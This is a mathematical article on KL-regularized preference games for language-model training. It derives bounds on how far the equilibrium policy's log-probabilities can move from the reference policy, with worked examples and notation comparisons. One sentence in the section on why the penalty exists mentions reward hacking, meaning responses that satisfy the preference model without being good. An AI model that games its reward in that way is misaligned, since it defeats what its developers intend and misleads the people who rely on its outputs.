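# The bound on the log-probability ratio to the reference policy in KL-regularized preference games

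## Preference games and the penalty for leaving the reference policy

Developers usually finish a language model by training it on human judgments. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely. A KL-regularized preference game is one mathematical form of this training. Two players each choose a probability distribution over responses, a preference model compares the responses they draw, and a penalty discourages each player from moving away from a fixed reference model. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) introduced the game in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* as an alternative to training on a reward score. The weight of the penalty limits how much more or less likely any single response can be under the game's solution than it is under the reference model. The limit applies to every response separately, so it is stricter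 than a cap on the average change.

### Policies and preference models

A policy π is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is a policy that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed policy that training penalizes a model for moving away from. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in language-model training, the reference policy is typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. If policies can be chosen freely for each prompt, the game splits into a separate game for every prompt, so the formulas below omit the prompt.

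A preference model takes two responses y and y' and returns a number P(y ≻ y') between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Munos and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to produce this number for pairs of summaries, using 92,820 human comparisons. At its best, the model agreed with the human raters on about 78% of test pairs, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

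The theory assumes that the preference model is antisymmetric:

P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1.

The preference probabilities must satisfy P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, so P(y ≻ y) = 1/2. A neural network that reads two responses in order can break this rule, for instance by assigning a higher probability to whichever comes first. Replacing P(y ≻ y') with the average of P(y ≻ y') and 1 − P(y' ≻ y) restores it.

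The win probability p(y) of a response y is its chance of beating a response drawn from the opponent's policy π', which is the average of P(y ≻ y') over draws y' from π'. The average of p(y) over responses y drawn from π is P(π ≻ π'), the probability that π beats π'. Any policy beats itself with probability 1/2, because the two draws are interchangeable.

### Why one score per response is not enough

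The older approach gives each response y a single score r(y). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning scores into preferences, y beats y' with probability exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))). This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Majority preferences can form a cycle, which no assignment of a single score to each response can represent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each of these preferences has probability 2/3. A score r that agreed with all of them would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A preference model can represent the cycle because it assigns a separate number to each pair.

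Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, barring exact ties, some score reproduces every majority preference between responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Reproducing the probabilities is harder. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C with probability 0.69, regardless of how often people actually prefer A to C.

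Liu and colleagues showed that when three or more annotators' rankings are drawn at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This may be only a limited problem for scores, because the result counts a single cycle anywhere in a long list of responses, including cycles that involve responses no trained model would write or win rates close to 50%. Still, *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites observations of cycles in both human feedback and annotations by language models.

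In a cycle no response is best, but no policy can beat the one that draws A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. Every response wins against this mixture with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, so no opponent can win more than half the time. Two players who both use the mixture are at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

Munos and colleagues alter a cycle of this kind by making one of three groups of annotators rarer by a small amount ε. The policy that maximizes a fitted Bradley–Terry score then puts all its probability on one response, and on a different one if ε changes sign. The game's equilibrium only shifts from 1/3 each to 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 − ε. This comparison somewhat overstates the game's advantage, because developers normally maximize scores under a KL penalty too, and with the penalty the score-maximizing policy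 also changes smoothly.

Their second example is more relevant here because the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Three responses have scores 0, log 9 and log 2. The policy is restricted so that if it uses the first two, it must use them in the ratio 2 to 1. That mixture has a higher average score than the third response alone (0.73 against 0.69), but the third response beats the mixture with probability 50/99. Maximizing scores and maximizing wins can therefore favor different policies when the policy is restricted, because a very high score counts in full toward an average, whereas a win probability cannot exceed 1.

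### Measuring the distance from the reference

The log ratio of a response y is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A log ratio of 1 nat means the policy gives the response about 2.72 times its reference probability, and −1 nat means the probability is lower by the same factor. The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so a shift of 0.02 nats on each of 200 tokens adds up to 4 nats, a factor of about 55.

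The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π, π_ref) is the average log ratio over responses drawn from π. Suppose the reference gives A and B probability 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log ratios are log 1.6 = 0.47 nats for A and log 0.4 = −0.92 nats for B, and the divergence is

0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92 ≈ 0.19 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference never produces.

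The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a single response changes greatly. If training raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and scales the others down slightly to compensate, the log ratio of that response is 6.9 nats, but the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. This hardly matters if the response is a harmless turn of phrase, but if it contains dangerous instructions, the thousandfold increase is the number to worry about.

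### The regularized game

In the game of Munos and colleagues, one player chooses π, the other chooses π', and the first player's payoff is

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π, π_ref) + τ KL(π', π_ref).

The first term rewards the player for winning comparisons. The second penalizes divergence from the reference policy, with each nat lowering the payoff by τ units of win probability, where τ is the regularization strength. The last term adds the opponent's penalty to the player's payoff. It does not affect the player's best choice of π, because the player does not control π', but it makes the two payoffs sum to exactly 1, so any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other.

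The earlier policy, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, wins with probability 0.56 if A beats B with probability 0.7 and the opponent stays at the reference. At τ = 0.1, the penalty for its divergence is 0.019, so its payoff is 0.541, more than the 0.5 it would get by staying at the reference. At τ = 0.5, the penalty for the same divergence is 0.096 and the payoff falls to 0.464, so staying at the reference is better.

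Munos and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing departures from the reference policy. First, a preference model may be more accurate on responses like those of the reference, since the reference may well have produced the model's training data. Far from the reference, the model extrapolates, and a policy trained against it can exploit its errors. Second, designers may also want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, list failures that often follow when training maximizes preference alone, including reward hacking (responses that satisfy the preference model without being good) and a collapse of diversity. The safety argument depends on how good the reference is, however, because the penalty makes its bad habits harder to unlearn as well as its good ones.

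Training against an opponent that never changes keeps the penalty but removes the game, as in Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Munos and colleagues tried a fixed opponent, the reference policy, in their summarization experiment, with the same τ as their other game-trained models. They used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, to judge the results. The model trained this way beat the reference in 94% of comparisons but lost 79% of comparisons to a model that had trained against itself. They suspect it overfitted to its one opponent. The size of the gap is uncertain because they did not tune the learning rate or the number of training steps for each method.

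### One equilibrium, with value 1/2

Munos and colleagues proved that the regularized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for any τ > 0. Both players use the same policy, π*, at this equilibrium.

If two different policies have the same payoff against a fixed opponent, an equal mixture of them has a higher payoff than either. The mixture's win probability is the average of theirs, because win probability is linear in π, but its KL divergence from the reference is below their average, because KL divergence is strictly convex. Each opponent therefore has only one best reply. The payoff is strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π', so the minimax theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium.

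The game has only one equilibrium. In a constant-sum game, the first player's policy from one equilibrium also forms an equilibrium with the second player's policy from another. If there were two different equilibria, some policy would therefore have two best replies, but each policy has only one. The equilibrium is also symmetric. The rules are the same for both players, so exchanging their policies gives an equilibrium too, and because there is only one, the two policies must be the same. The two penalties then cancel, and the value of the game is P(π* ≻ π*) = 1/2.

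Much of this holds beyond the game above. Lee and colleagues obtain the value 1/2 for a broad class of penalties, so the result does not depend on the logarithm in the KL divergence. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) similarly proves that the value is 0 when payoffs sum to 0 instead of 1. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extends existence and uniqueness to multi-turn conversations. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, prove uniqueness and symmetry for players who also care about the risk of losing badly. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, the term used in economics.

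The value has a practical reading. No opponent can push the payoff of π* below 1/2, and the reference policy is one possible opponent, which pays no penalty. Hence

P(π* ≻ π_ref) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π*, π_ref).

The equilibrium policy π* must beat the reference policy by enough to offset the penalty for departing from it. This analysis treats a policy as a list of probabilities that can be set directly. The payoff need not be concave in a neural network's weights, so training can end at a policy other than π*.

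### Notation

Here τ denotes the regularization strength and π_ref the reference policy. Papers on the same game use different symbols for both, and some letters stand for unrelated quantities in different papers.

| Source | Price of one nat (or penalty strength) | Reference policy | Letters that mean something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | τ | μ | η is a learning rate, β a mixture weight |
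| Horwitz and colleagues | β | π_ref | μ is the opponent's distribution |
| Wu and colleagues | 1/η | π_0 | |
| Lee and colleagues | 1/η | no fixed symbol | μ turns a number into a probability, β describes the curvature of the penalty |
| *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* | α | μ | |

These differences in notation can cause large errors. In the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues, the strongest model had β = 0.125 and τ = 0.008, where τ is the regularization strength. A reader who mistook β for the regularization strength would overestimate the penalty by a factor of about sixteen. An η of 10 in the notation of Wu and colleagues corresponds to a τ of 0.1.

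### The distance in question

Without a penalty, the equilibrium can lie arbitrarily far from the reference. Liu and colleagues proved that if one response beats every other with probability above one half, the unpenalized equilibrium puts all its probability on that response. In one of their examples, the winning response beats its three rivals with probabilities of only 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. If the reference gave that response a probability of one in a billion, its log ratio at equilibrium would be 20.7 nats. With a penalty coefficient of τ = 0.1, the same shift would incur a penalty of 2.07, more than twice the payoff from winning with certainty.

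## Deriving the bound on the log ratio

At equilibrium, every log ratio to the reference lies between −1/τ and 1/τ. With τ = 0.1, these limits are −10 and 10 nats, so a response with a reference probability of one in a billion ends up with a probability of at most about one in 45,000. Raising its probability to nearly 1 would take a log ratio of about 20.7 nats, which the bound rules out. The proof uses only the form of a player's best reply and the fact that win probabilities lie between 0 and 1.

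### The best reply to a fixed opponent

Suppose the opponent's policy π' does not change. Each response then has a fixed win probability p(y), and the opponent's own penalty is a constant that the player can ignore. The player chooses π to maximize

Σ π(y) p(y) − τ KL(π, π_ref),

where the sum runs over all responses. The solution is an exponential tilt of the reference policy: multiply each reference probability by exp(p(y)/τ), then rescale so that the total is 1. Call the result q:

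q(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/τ).

The normalizer Z is the average of exp(p(y)/τ) over responses drawn from the reference.

To see why q is best, take logarithms and solve for the win probability:

p(y) = τ log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

Now average both sides over responses drawn from an arbitrary policy π and subtract that policy's penalty. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

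Σ π(y) p(y) − τ KL(π, π_ref) = τ log Z − τ KL(π, q).

The player cannot change τ log Z. The remaining term is never positive, and it is zero only when π = q. So q is the unique best reply, and any other policy π falls short of it by exactly τ KL(π, q). Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves the same identity for infinite sets of responses when the scores are bounded.

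The normalizer drops out when two responses are compared with each other:

log(q(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(q(y')/π_ref(y')) = (p(y) − p(y'))/τ.

At τ = 0.1, an advantage of one percentage point in win probability multiplies the odds of y against y' by e^0.1, or about 1.11. An advantage of 50 points multiplies them by e^5, or about 148.

### The equilibrium as a fixed point

At the equilibrium the opponent is π* itself, so π* must be the best reply to π*:

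π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y)/τ) / Z, where p(y) = P(y ≻ π*).

The equilibrium policy appears on both sides of the equation because the win probabilities depend on it. In general, the equation has no closed-form solution. Wu and colleagues solved it numerically in games with six responses by putting a policy into the right-hand side, taking the result as the next policy, and repeating. This converged in their simulations, which used values of τ from 1/3 to 1, but it may not converge for smaller τ. If three responses beat one another in a cycle with certainty and the reference is uniform, each round multiplies a small error by about 0.29/τ, so the iteration moves away from the equilibrium when τ is below about 0.29.

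Horwitz and colleagues write the same equation in terms of logits, the unnormalized log probabilities that a language model computes. The equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus 1/τ times the win probabilities. They call the solution a quantal response equilibrium, after a concept that the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. In such an equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones but do not always choose the best, and each player's choice probabilities account for the other's imperfect choices. In the usual logit version, the odds between two actions depend on the exponential of the difference in their payoffs. The preference game has the same structure, except that a player indifferent between all responses would follow the reference policy instead of choosing uniformly.

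The best-reply identity also gives the exact cost of leaving the equilibrium. Against π*, a policy π has payoff

1/2 − τ KL(π, π*),

since π* itself has payoff 1/2. Kang derives the uniqueness of the equilibrium from this identity.

### The two-sided bound

Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, the factor exp(p(y)/τ) lies between 1 and e^(1/τ). Z is an average of such factors, so it lies in the same interval. Dividing one by the other gives

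e^(−1/τ) ≤ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ e^(1/τ),

and taking logarithms gives

−1/τ ≤ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) ≤ 1/τ.

The comparison formula above limits the difference between any two log ratios in the same game to 1/τ, so two responses cannot be at opposite extremes. If one response has a log ratio of 0.8/τ, no other response can have a log ratio below −0.2/τ.

In Proposition 1, Wu and colleagues show that the equilibrium policy is a tilt of the reference by some function with values in [0, 1], and so is the policy that maximizes a reward in [0, 1] under a KL penalty. Their Lemma 1 then bounds the ratio to the interval [e^(−η), e^η], where η = 1/τ. They point out that the optimal policy therefore gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as the reference, so it stays random whenever the reference is random.

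Wu and colleagues describe the bounded ratio as a property that earlier studies "largely overlooked". That is a fairer description of how little theorists had used the property than of the algebra, since the same paper calls the tilt for reward maximization well known, and the bound follows from it in one line. Kang states the equilibrium version separately, as Lemma 22, for finite sets of responses, and proves it as above, by noting that the exponential factor and the normalizer both lie in [1, e^η].

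Munos and colleagues imply the bound but do not state it. Their proof of uniqueness contains the derivative of a player's payoff with respect to the probability of each response, which is

p(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

minus a constant. At the equilibrium this quantity must be the same for every response, because otherwise the player could gain by shifting probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives the tilt, and the range of p then gives the bound.

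### Tighter limits on each side

The two-sided bound ignores the fact that π* plays against itself. Using that fact halves the lower side.

Take the log ratio p(y)/τ − log Z and average it over responses drawn from π*. The average log ratio is KL(π*, π_ref) by definition. The average win probability is P(π* ≻ π*) = 1/2. Hence

KL(π*, π_ref) = 1/(2τ) − log Z.

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so log Z ≤ 1/(2τ), and every response satisfies

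log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) ≥ (p(y) − 1/2)/τ ≥ −1/(2τ).

At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium can make a response at most e^5 ≈ 148 times less likely than it was under the reference policy, whereas the two-sided bound allowed a factor of about 22,000. The middle expression is often more useful than the last one because it implies that a response never becomes less likely if it wins at least half its comparisons with π*.

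For the upper side we need a lower limit on Z. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(p(y)/τ) is at least the exponential of the average of p(y)/τ. Averaging over the reference gives

log Z ≥ P(π_ref ≻ π*)/τ,

and therefore

log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) ≤ (p(y) − P(π_ref ≻ π*))/τ.

Since p(y) is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most P(π* ≻ π_ref)/τ. If the equilibrium policy beats the reference in 70% of comparisons at τ = 0.1, no response can gain more than 7 nats of log-probability over the reference, which is a factor of about 1,100 in probability.

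Together, the two limits confine each log ratio to an interval of width (P(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ, which is 2 nats in this example. If a response wins 60% of its comparisons with π*, its log ratio must lie between 1 and 3 nats.

The upper limit is stricter for common responses than for rare ones because a response only ties with itself. Therefore p(y) cannot exceed 1 − π*(y)/2, and the log ratio cannot exceed (1 − π*(y)/2)/τ. If a response makes up 90% of the equilibrium's output at τ = 0.1, its log ratio is at most 5.5 nats, so the reference must produce it at least about 0.4% of the time. The two-sided bound alone would allow a reference probability as low as 0.004%.

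The lower limit on Z also gives a bound on the average shift:

KL(π*, π_ref) ≤ (P(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ ≤ 1/(2τ).

The first inequality is a rearrangement of the earlier result that π* must beat the reference by enough to cover its penalty. The fixed point shows exactly how much slack that result leaves. Averaging the log ratio over the reference instead of over π* gives

−KL(π_ref, π*) = P(π_ref ≻ π*)/τ − log Z.

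Subtracting this from the formula for KL(π*, π_ref) removes the normalizer:

KL(π*, π_ref) + KL(π_ref, π*) = (P(π* ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ.

So the equilibrium's win rate against the reference determines the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions. At τ = 0.1, a win rate of 70% means the two divergences add up to exactly 2 nats, regardless of what the responses are or how many there are.

The halved lower limit also strengthens an existing guarantee. Kang analyzes a learner that draws pairs of responses from its current equilibrium policy, and the analysis requires that every pair the reference could produce keeps appearing. The two-sided bound, applied to both responses, guarantees that each pair appears at least e^(−2/τ) times as often as under the reference. The lower limit of −1/(2τ) improves this to e^(−1/τ). At τ = 0.1, the guaranteed frequency rises from about two billionths of the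 reference frequency to about 1/22,000 of it, and the guaranteed learning rate in Kang's theorem for general preferences rises by the same factor.

### Sets of responses

A designer usually cares about a kind of response, such as refusals or answers that contain a particular falsehood, and many different texts belong to each kind. Let E be any set of responses, and let π(E) be the total probability that a policy gives to the set. Adding up the limits for its members gives

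e^(−1/(2τ)) π_ref(E) ≤ π*(E) ≤ e^(1/τ) π_ref(E).

The bound does not depend on the size of the set of responses, and it holds for all sets at once, so nobody has to specify a set before training. It also holds after averaging over prompts. If the reference policy produces a kind of response on one prompt in a million, the equilibrium policy produces it on at most e^(1/τ) prompts in a million from the same distribution.

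The upper limit is empty when the set is common enough. At τ = 0.1 it exceeds 1 for any set with reference probability above about 1 in 22,000. The lower limit still gives some information about such a set when applied to its complement:

π*(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−1/(2τ)) (1 − π_ref(E)).

If the reference produces E once in a thousand responses, this allows π* to produce it up to 99.3% of the time. The bound then guarantees only that the other responses keep a nonzero probability.

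### Tokens

The limit on the whole response is a single total shared by all its tokens, so a longer response does not allow more total drift from the reference policy.

Let s be a prefix, the part of a response written so far. Define

V(s) = τ log(average of exp(p(y)/τ) over ways that the reference could complete s).

For a prefix s, V(s) is a kind of average of the win probabilities of the responses that can still complete s, with extra weight on the high ones. It always lies between 0 and 1. For the empty prefix, V is τ log Z. For a finished response y, nothing remains to average, so V(y) = p(y).

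A prefix defines a set, namely all the responses that begin with it. Summing the tilt over that set gives

π*(s) = π_ref(s) exp(V(s)/τ) / Z.

The probability of the next token a is the probability of the longer prefix sa divided by the probability of s. The normalizer cancels, so the log ratio of one token is

log(π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = (V(sa) − V(s))/τ.

A token becomes more likely if it raises V and less likely if it lowers V. When we add the log ratios of all tokens in a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the ends remain:

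(p(y) − V(empty prefix))/τ = p(y)/τ − log Z.

This is the log ratio of the whole response. The same cancellation works for any consecutive stretch of tokens, so the total log ratio of any sentence or paragraph in the response, given the text before it, is at most 1/τ in magnitude.

At τ = 0.1, the log ratio can average at most 0.05 nats per token over a 200-token response, and at most 0.005 over a 2,000-token response. The shift can be uneven across tokens. For example, if the first word decides whether the model refuses, that word may account for almost all of the shift. The bound limits only the net change. Because upward and downward shifts cancel, the absolute log ratios of the tokens can add up to more than 1/τ.

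*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* proves that the KL divergence between two policies over a whole interaction is the expected sum of their divergences at each step. None of these terms is negative, so a large divergence at one step cannot be offset at another. At equilibrium, the expected sum is at most 1/(2τ). For a 200-token response at τ = 0.1, that is an average of at most 0.025 nats per token.

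The same paper defines the value of a partial conversation as the expected chance of winning from that point on, minus the penalties still to come. When each step is a single token, V(s) at equilibrium is exactly this value. The opponent writes its own response from the beginning and does not have to continue from s. Even so, V(s) lies between the lowest and highest values of V(sa), so choosing the token a with the highest V(sa) never lowers the value.

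The cancellation fails when someone else writes part of the text. In a conversation, a user's reply can lower V after the model's turn has raised it, and the model's next turn can then raise it again. Each model turn still has a log ratio between −1/τ and 1/τ, but that bound no longer applies to their sum, which could in principle reach 10/τ in magnitude over ten model turns. The limit of 1/(2τ) on the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, still holds for whole conversations because it follows from the value of the game alone.

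### What breaks each part

**Scores outside [0, 1].** The bound depends on the width of the score interval, not its position, because adding a constant to every score multiplies the numerator and Z by the same factor. If scores span a width R, the log ratios lie between −R/τ and R/τ. Kang gives this bound for scores between −B and B, where the limit is 2B/τ. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed range. A response that beats another 99% of the time scores 4.6 higher, so maximizing scores at τ = 0.1 shifts the log odds between the two by 46 nats. A preference game at the same τ can shift them by at most 10. Adding bonuses for length or format to the win probability also widens the range.

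Horwitz and colleagues note that the form of the fixed point depends on the KL penalty as well as on the constant sum of the payoffs. The direction of the divergence also matters. Suppose the opponent plays the reference policy, its common responses all tie with one another, and one response with a reference probability of one in a billion beats them all. With the usual penalty at τ = 0.1, the best reply raises that response's log probability by about 5 nats, which leaves it very rare. If the penalty were τ KL(π_ref, π) instead, the best reply would produce it about 80% of the time.

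If the judge is not antisymmetric, the two-sided bound still holds, since it uses only the range of the scores. The halved lower bound can fail, because the average score of π* against itself need not be 1/2. Suppose a judge returns 1 whenever A comes first, even against another copy of A, and 0 when B comes first against A. If the reference gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, then at τ = 0.1 the log ratio of B is about −9.9 nats, far below the limit of −5. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders, as described earlier, raises it to about −4.9. Without antisymmetry, several policies may also be best replies to themselves.

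In the risk-averse games of Horwitz and colleagues, a risk-adjusted score replaces the average win probability in the tilt. If that score is the average over a response's worst comparisons, it still lies between 0 and 1, and its average under π* is at most 1/2, so both the two-sided bound and the halved lower bound still hold.

The tilt multiplies each reference probability by a finite number, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability however often it would win, and its log ratio is undefined. A language model's softmax gives every token positive probability, so exact zeros arise mainly when developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling. The bound also does not cover a system that uses the scores to rank responses and always returns the top one, a kind of selection Kang studies. The log ratio of that response is −log π_ref(y), which has no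 upper limit.

**A policy class that cannot represent π*.** The derivation assumes that the player can set the probability of each response separately. A neural network shares its weights across responses, so making one response more likely can also make another more likely. Suppose that a network can produce only two policies. One is the reference, which gives A and C a probability of almost 0.5 each and B a probability of one in a billion. The other gives A probability 0.95 and B probability 0.05. A always beats C, and B always loses to both. At τ = 0.1, the second policy beats the reference with probability 0.71 and incurs a penalty of 0.15, for a payoff of 0.56. Both players therefore choose it, and the log ratio of B is 17.7 nats, which exceeds the bound of 10 for unrestricted policies.

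The KL bound still holds in this example. It requires only that the reference be one of the available policies and that both players use the same policy at equilibrium. If the divergence exceeded the bound, a player could do better by returning to the reference. The divergence here is 1.5 nats, within the limit of (0.71 − 0.5)/0.1 = 2.1. For a network of limited flexibility, the game therefore still limits the average log ratio, but the log ratio of a single rare response can be much larger than 1/τ.

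## Calculating how much of the bound a given game uses

No log ratio can exceed 1/τ when players set every probability freely, but many games stay far below that limit. How far the equilibrium moves from the reference depends on which responses win, how reliably they win, and how often the reference produces them. At τ = 0.1, where the bound is 10 nats, the largest log ratio is 0 in a balanced cycle and 7.7 in a very long ranking, which is the maximum for any game.

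### Two responses

Suppose the only responses are A and B, and A beats B with probability q. Let a be the equilibrium probability of A. A response ties with a copy of itself, so the win probabilities are

p(A) = a/2 + (1 − a)q

p(B) = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)/2.

The difference p(A) − p(B) = q − 1/2 does not depend on a, because both responses lose the same amount of win probability when the opponent plays A more often. The equilibrium odds of A against B are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((q − 1/2)/τ), whatever the reference is. Even if A always wins, the log odds shift by only 1/(2τ) = 5 nats, half the bound.

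As a check, suppose A always beats B and has a reference probability of 0.001. Its odds rise from 1:999 to 148.4:999, so a = 0.129. The win probabilities are then 0.935 for A and 0.435 for B, which differ by 0.5 as they should. The log ratios are 4.86 for A and −0.14 for B.

The reference policy determines how the 5 nats divide between the two responses. If A is rare under the reference, nearly all of the shift goes to raising A's log ratio. If B is rare, nearly all of it goes to lowering B's log ratio, which approaches −5, so the lower limit of −1/(2τ) cannot be tightened for games in general.

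### Three ranked responses

A log ratio above 5 nats requires a third response. In a strict ranking, the higher response always wins, so two neighbors in the ranking have the same results against everything else. They differ only in comparisons with each other and with themselves, which gives the higher one an advantage in win probability of half their combined equilibrium probability. Adding these advantages from the bottom of the ranking to the top gives

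log ratio of top − log ratio of bottom = (1 − (π*(top) + π*(bottom))/2)/τ.

With two responses, the top and bottom responses have all the probability, so the difference is always 1/(2τ). With three, the middle response can have most of the probability instead.

Let A beat C, C beat B and A beat B, all with certainty. The fixed-point equation at τ = 0.1 has this solution:

| Response | Reference probability | Equilibrium probability | Win probability | Log ratio (nats) |
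|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000001 | 0.0017 | 0.999 | 7.41 |
| C | 0.026 | 0.796 | 0.600 | 3.42 |
| B | 0.974 | 0.203 | 0.101 | −1.57 |

The logarithm of the normalizer is 2.58. Dividing each win probability by 0.1 and subtracting 2.58 reproduces the last column. The average win probability under the equilibrium is 0.5.

A large log ratio for A requires that A win almost always and that the normalizer be small. The normalizer is small only if the reference's common responses usually lose to the equilibrium. With A and B alone, these requirements conflict. If A stays rare, the opponent mostly plays B, which ties with itself, so the normalizer isn't small. If A becomes common, it often ties with itself, so it no longer wins almost always. Adding C resolves the conflict because C beats B but loses to A.

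C's reference probability must be roughly right, though. If it were 0.5, C would have most of the equilibrium probability and would mostly tie with itself, and the log ratio of A would fall to about 5.7. If it were only 0.0001, B would still have most of the probability, and the log ratio of A would be about 5.1.

For other values of τ, let A be vanishingly rare and let b be the equilibrium probability of B. The log ratio of B is b/(2τ) − log Z, and it is at least log b because the reference probability of B is at most 1. The log ratio of A is 1/τ − log Z, so it is at least

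1/τ − b/(2τ) + log b.

This expression is largest at b = 2τ, where it equals 1/τ − 1 + log(2τ). Whenever τ is below 1/2, some reference probability for C gives this value of b. The construction reaches 74% of the bound at τ = 0.1, 95% at τ = 0.01 and 99% at τ = 0.001. The bound is therefore tight to leading order, so no bound of the form c/τ with c below 1 can hold for every game and every τ.

A makes up only 0.17% of the output, despite its large log ratio. Without the penalty, it would take all the probability, by Liu and colleagues' theorem on responses that beat every other response.

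### A continuum of ranked responses

In the third game, the responses are strictly ranked and so numerous that each has a negligible probability. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies the penalized game with preferences of this type, which arise when a reward model scores each response and the higher score always wins.

Let u be the fraction of the reference's output that ranks below a given response, and let G(u) be the fraction of the equilibrium's output that ranks below it. A response beats exactly the responses below it, so its win probability is G(u). The ratio of its equilibrium probability to its reference probability is the slope G′(u). The fixed-point equation becomes a differential equation:

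G′(u) = exp(G(u)/τ)/Z, with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1.

Multiplying both sides by exp(−G(u)/τ) and integrating from 0 to u gives

τ(1 − exp(−G(u)/τ)) = u/Z.

At u = 1 this yields 1/Z = τ(1 − e^(−1/τ)). Write k for 1 − e^(−1/τ). Solving for G and taking its slope then gives

π*/π_ref at u = τk/(1 − ku).

At τ = 0.1, the ratio rises from about τ, or 0.1, for the worst response to τ(e^(1/τ) − 1) ≈ 2,200 for the best. The log ratio runs from −2.3 to 7.7 nats, a spread of the full 1/τ = 10. Responses in the bottom 90% of the reference's output become less likely, and half of the equilibrium's output comes from the top 0.7%.

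The KL divergence from the reference is 1/(2τ) − log Z = 5 − 2.3 = 2.7 nats. The win rate over the reference is 1 minus the average of G, or 1 − τ + 1/(e^(1/τ) − 1) = 0.90. These numbers satisfy the identity that the KL divergences in the two directions sum to the win rate minus 0.5, divided by τ: 2.7 + 1.3 = (0.90 − 0.5)/0.1.

As the number of responses grows, finite rankings approach the same solution. With a million responses that are equally likely under the reference, the best one becomes about 2,180 times as likely at equilibrium. With a thousand, it becomes only about 360 times as likely, because it then makes up 36% of the equilibrium's output and is often compared with itself, which results in a tie.

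The high ratio at the top comes from playing against an opponent that also improves. If the opponent always played the reference, the formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) would give the same 90% win rate but a top ratio of only about 10. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) finds that the exponent of the tilt also depends on the trained policy's own distribution of scores in a different problem, where training rewards the best of k attempts.

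The continuum also sets the exact maximum for all antisymmetric games. Take any fraction s of the equilibrium's output. Responses in that fraction win half of their comparisons with one another, so their average win probability against the whole equilibrium is at least s/2. In the continuum, the worst fraction s wins exactly s/2, so no game can spread its win probabilities more widely. The fixed point implies that 1/Z is the average of exp(−p(y)/τ) under π*. This function is convex, so its average is greatest when the win probabilities are most spread out. The continuum therefore has the smallest possible normalizer, and for every response in every game

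log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) ≤ log(τ(e^(1/τ) − 1)) ≈ 1/τ − log(1/τ).

At τ = 0.1, the general bound, a factor of 22,000, is therefore ten times too large. The same argument lowers the limit on the KL divergence from 5 nats to 2.7.

### Disagreement among judges

The rankings above assume that the better response always wins. If people disagree, the equilibrium moves less. Suppose no preference probability exceeds q. By antisymmetry, none is below 1 − q, and win probabilities are averages of preferences, so they lie between 1 − q and q as well. Any two log ratios in the game then differ by at most

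(2q − 1)/τ.

At q = 0.8 and τ = 0.1, the limit is 6 nats. At q = 1/2, nothing moves.

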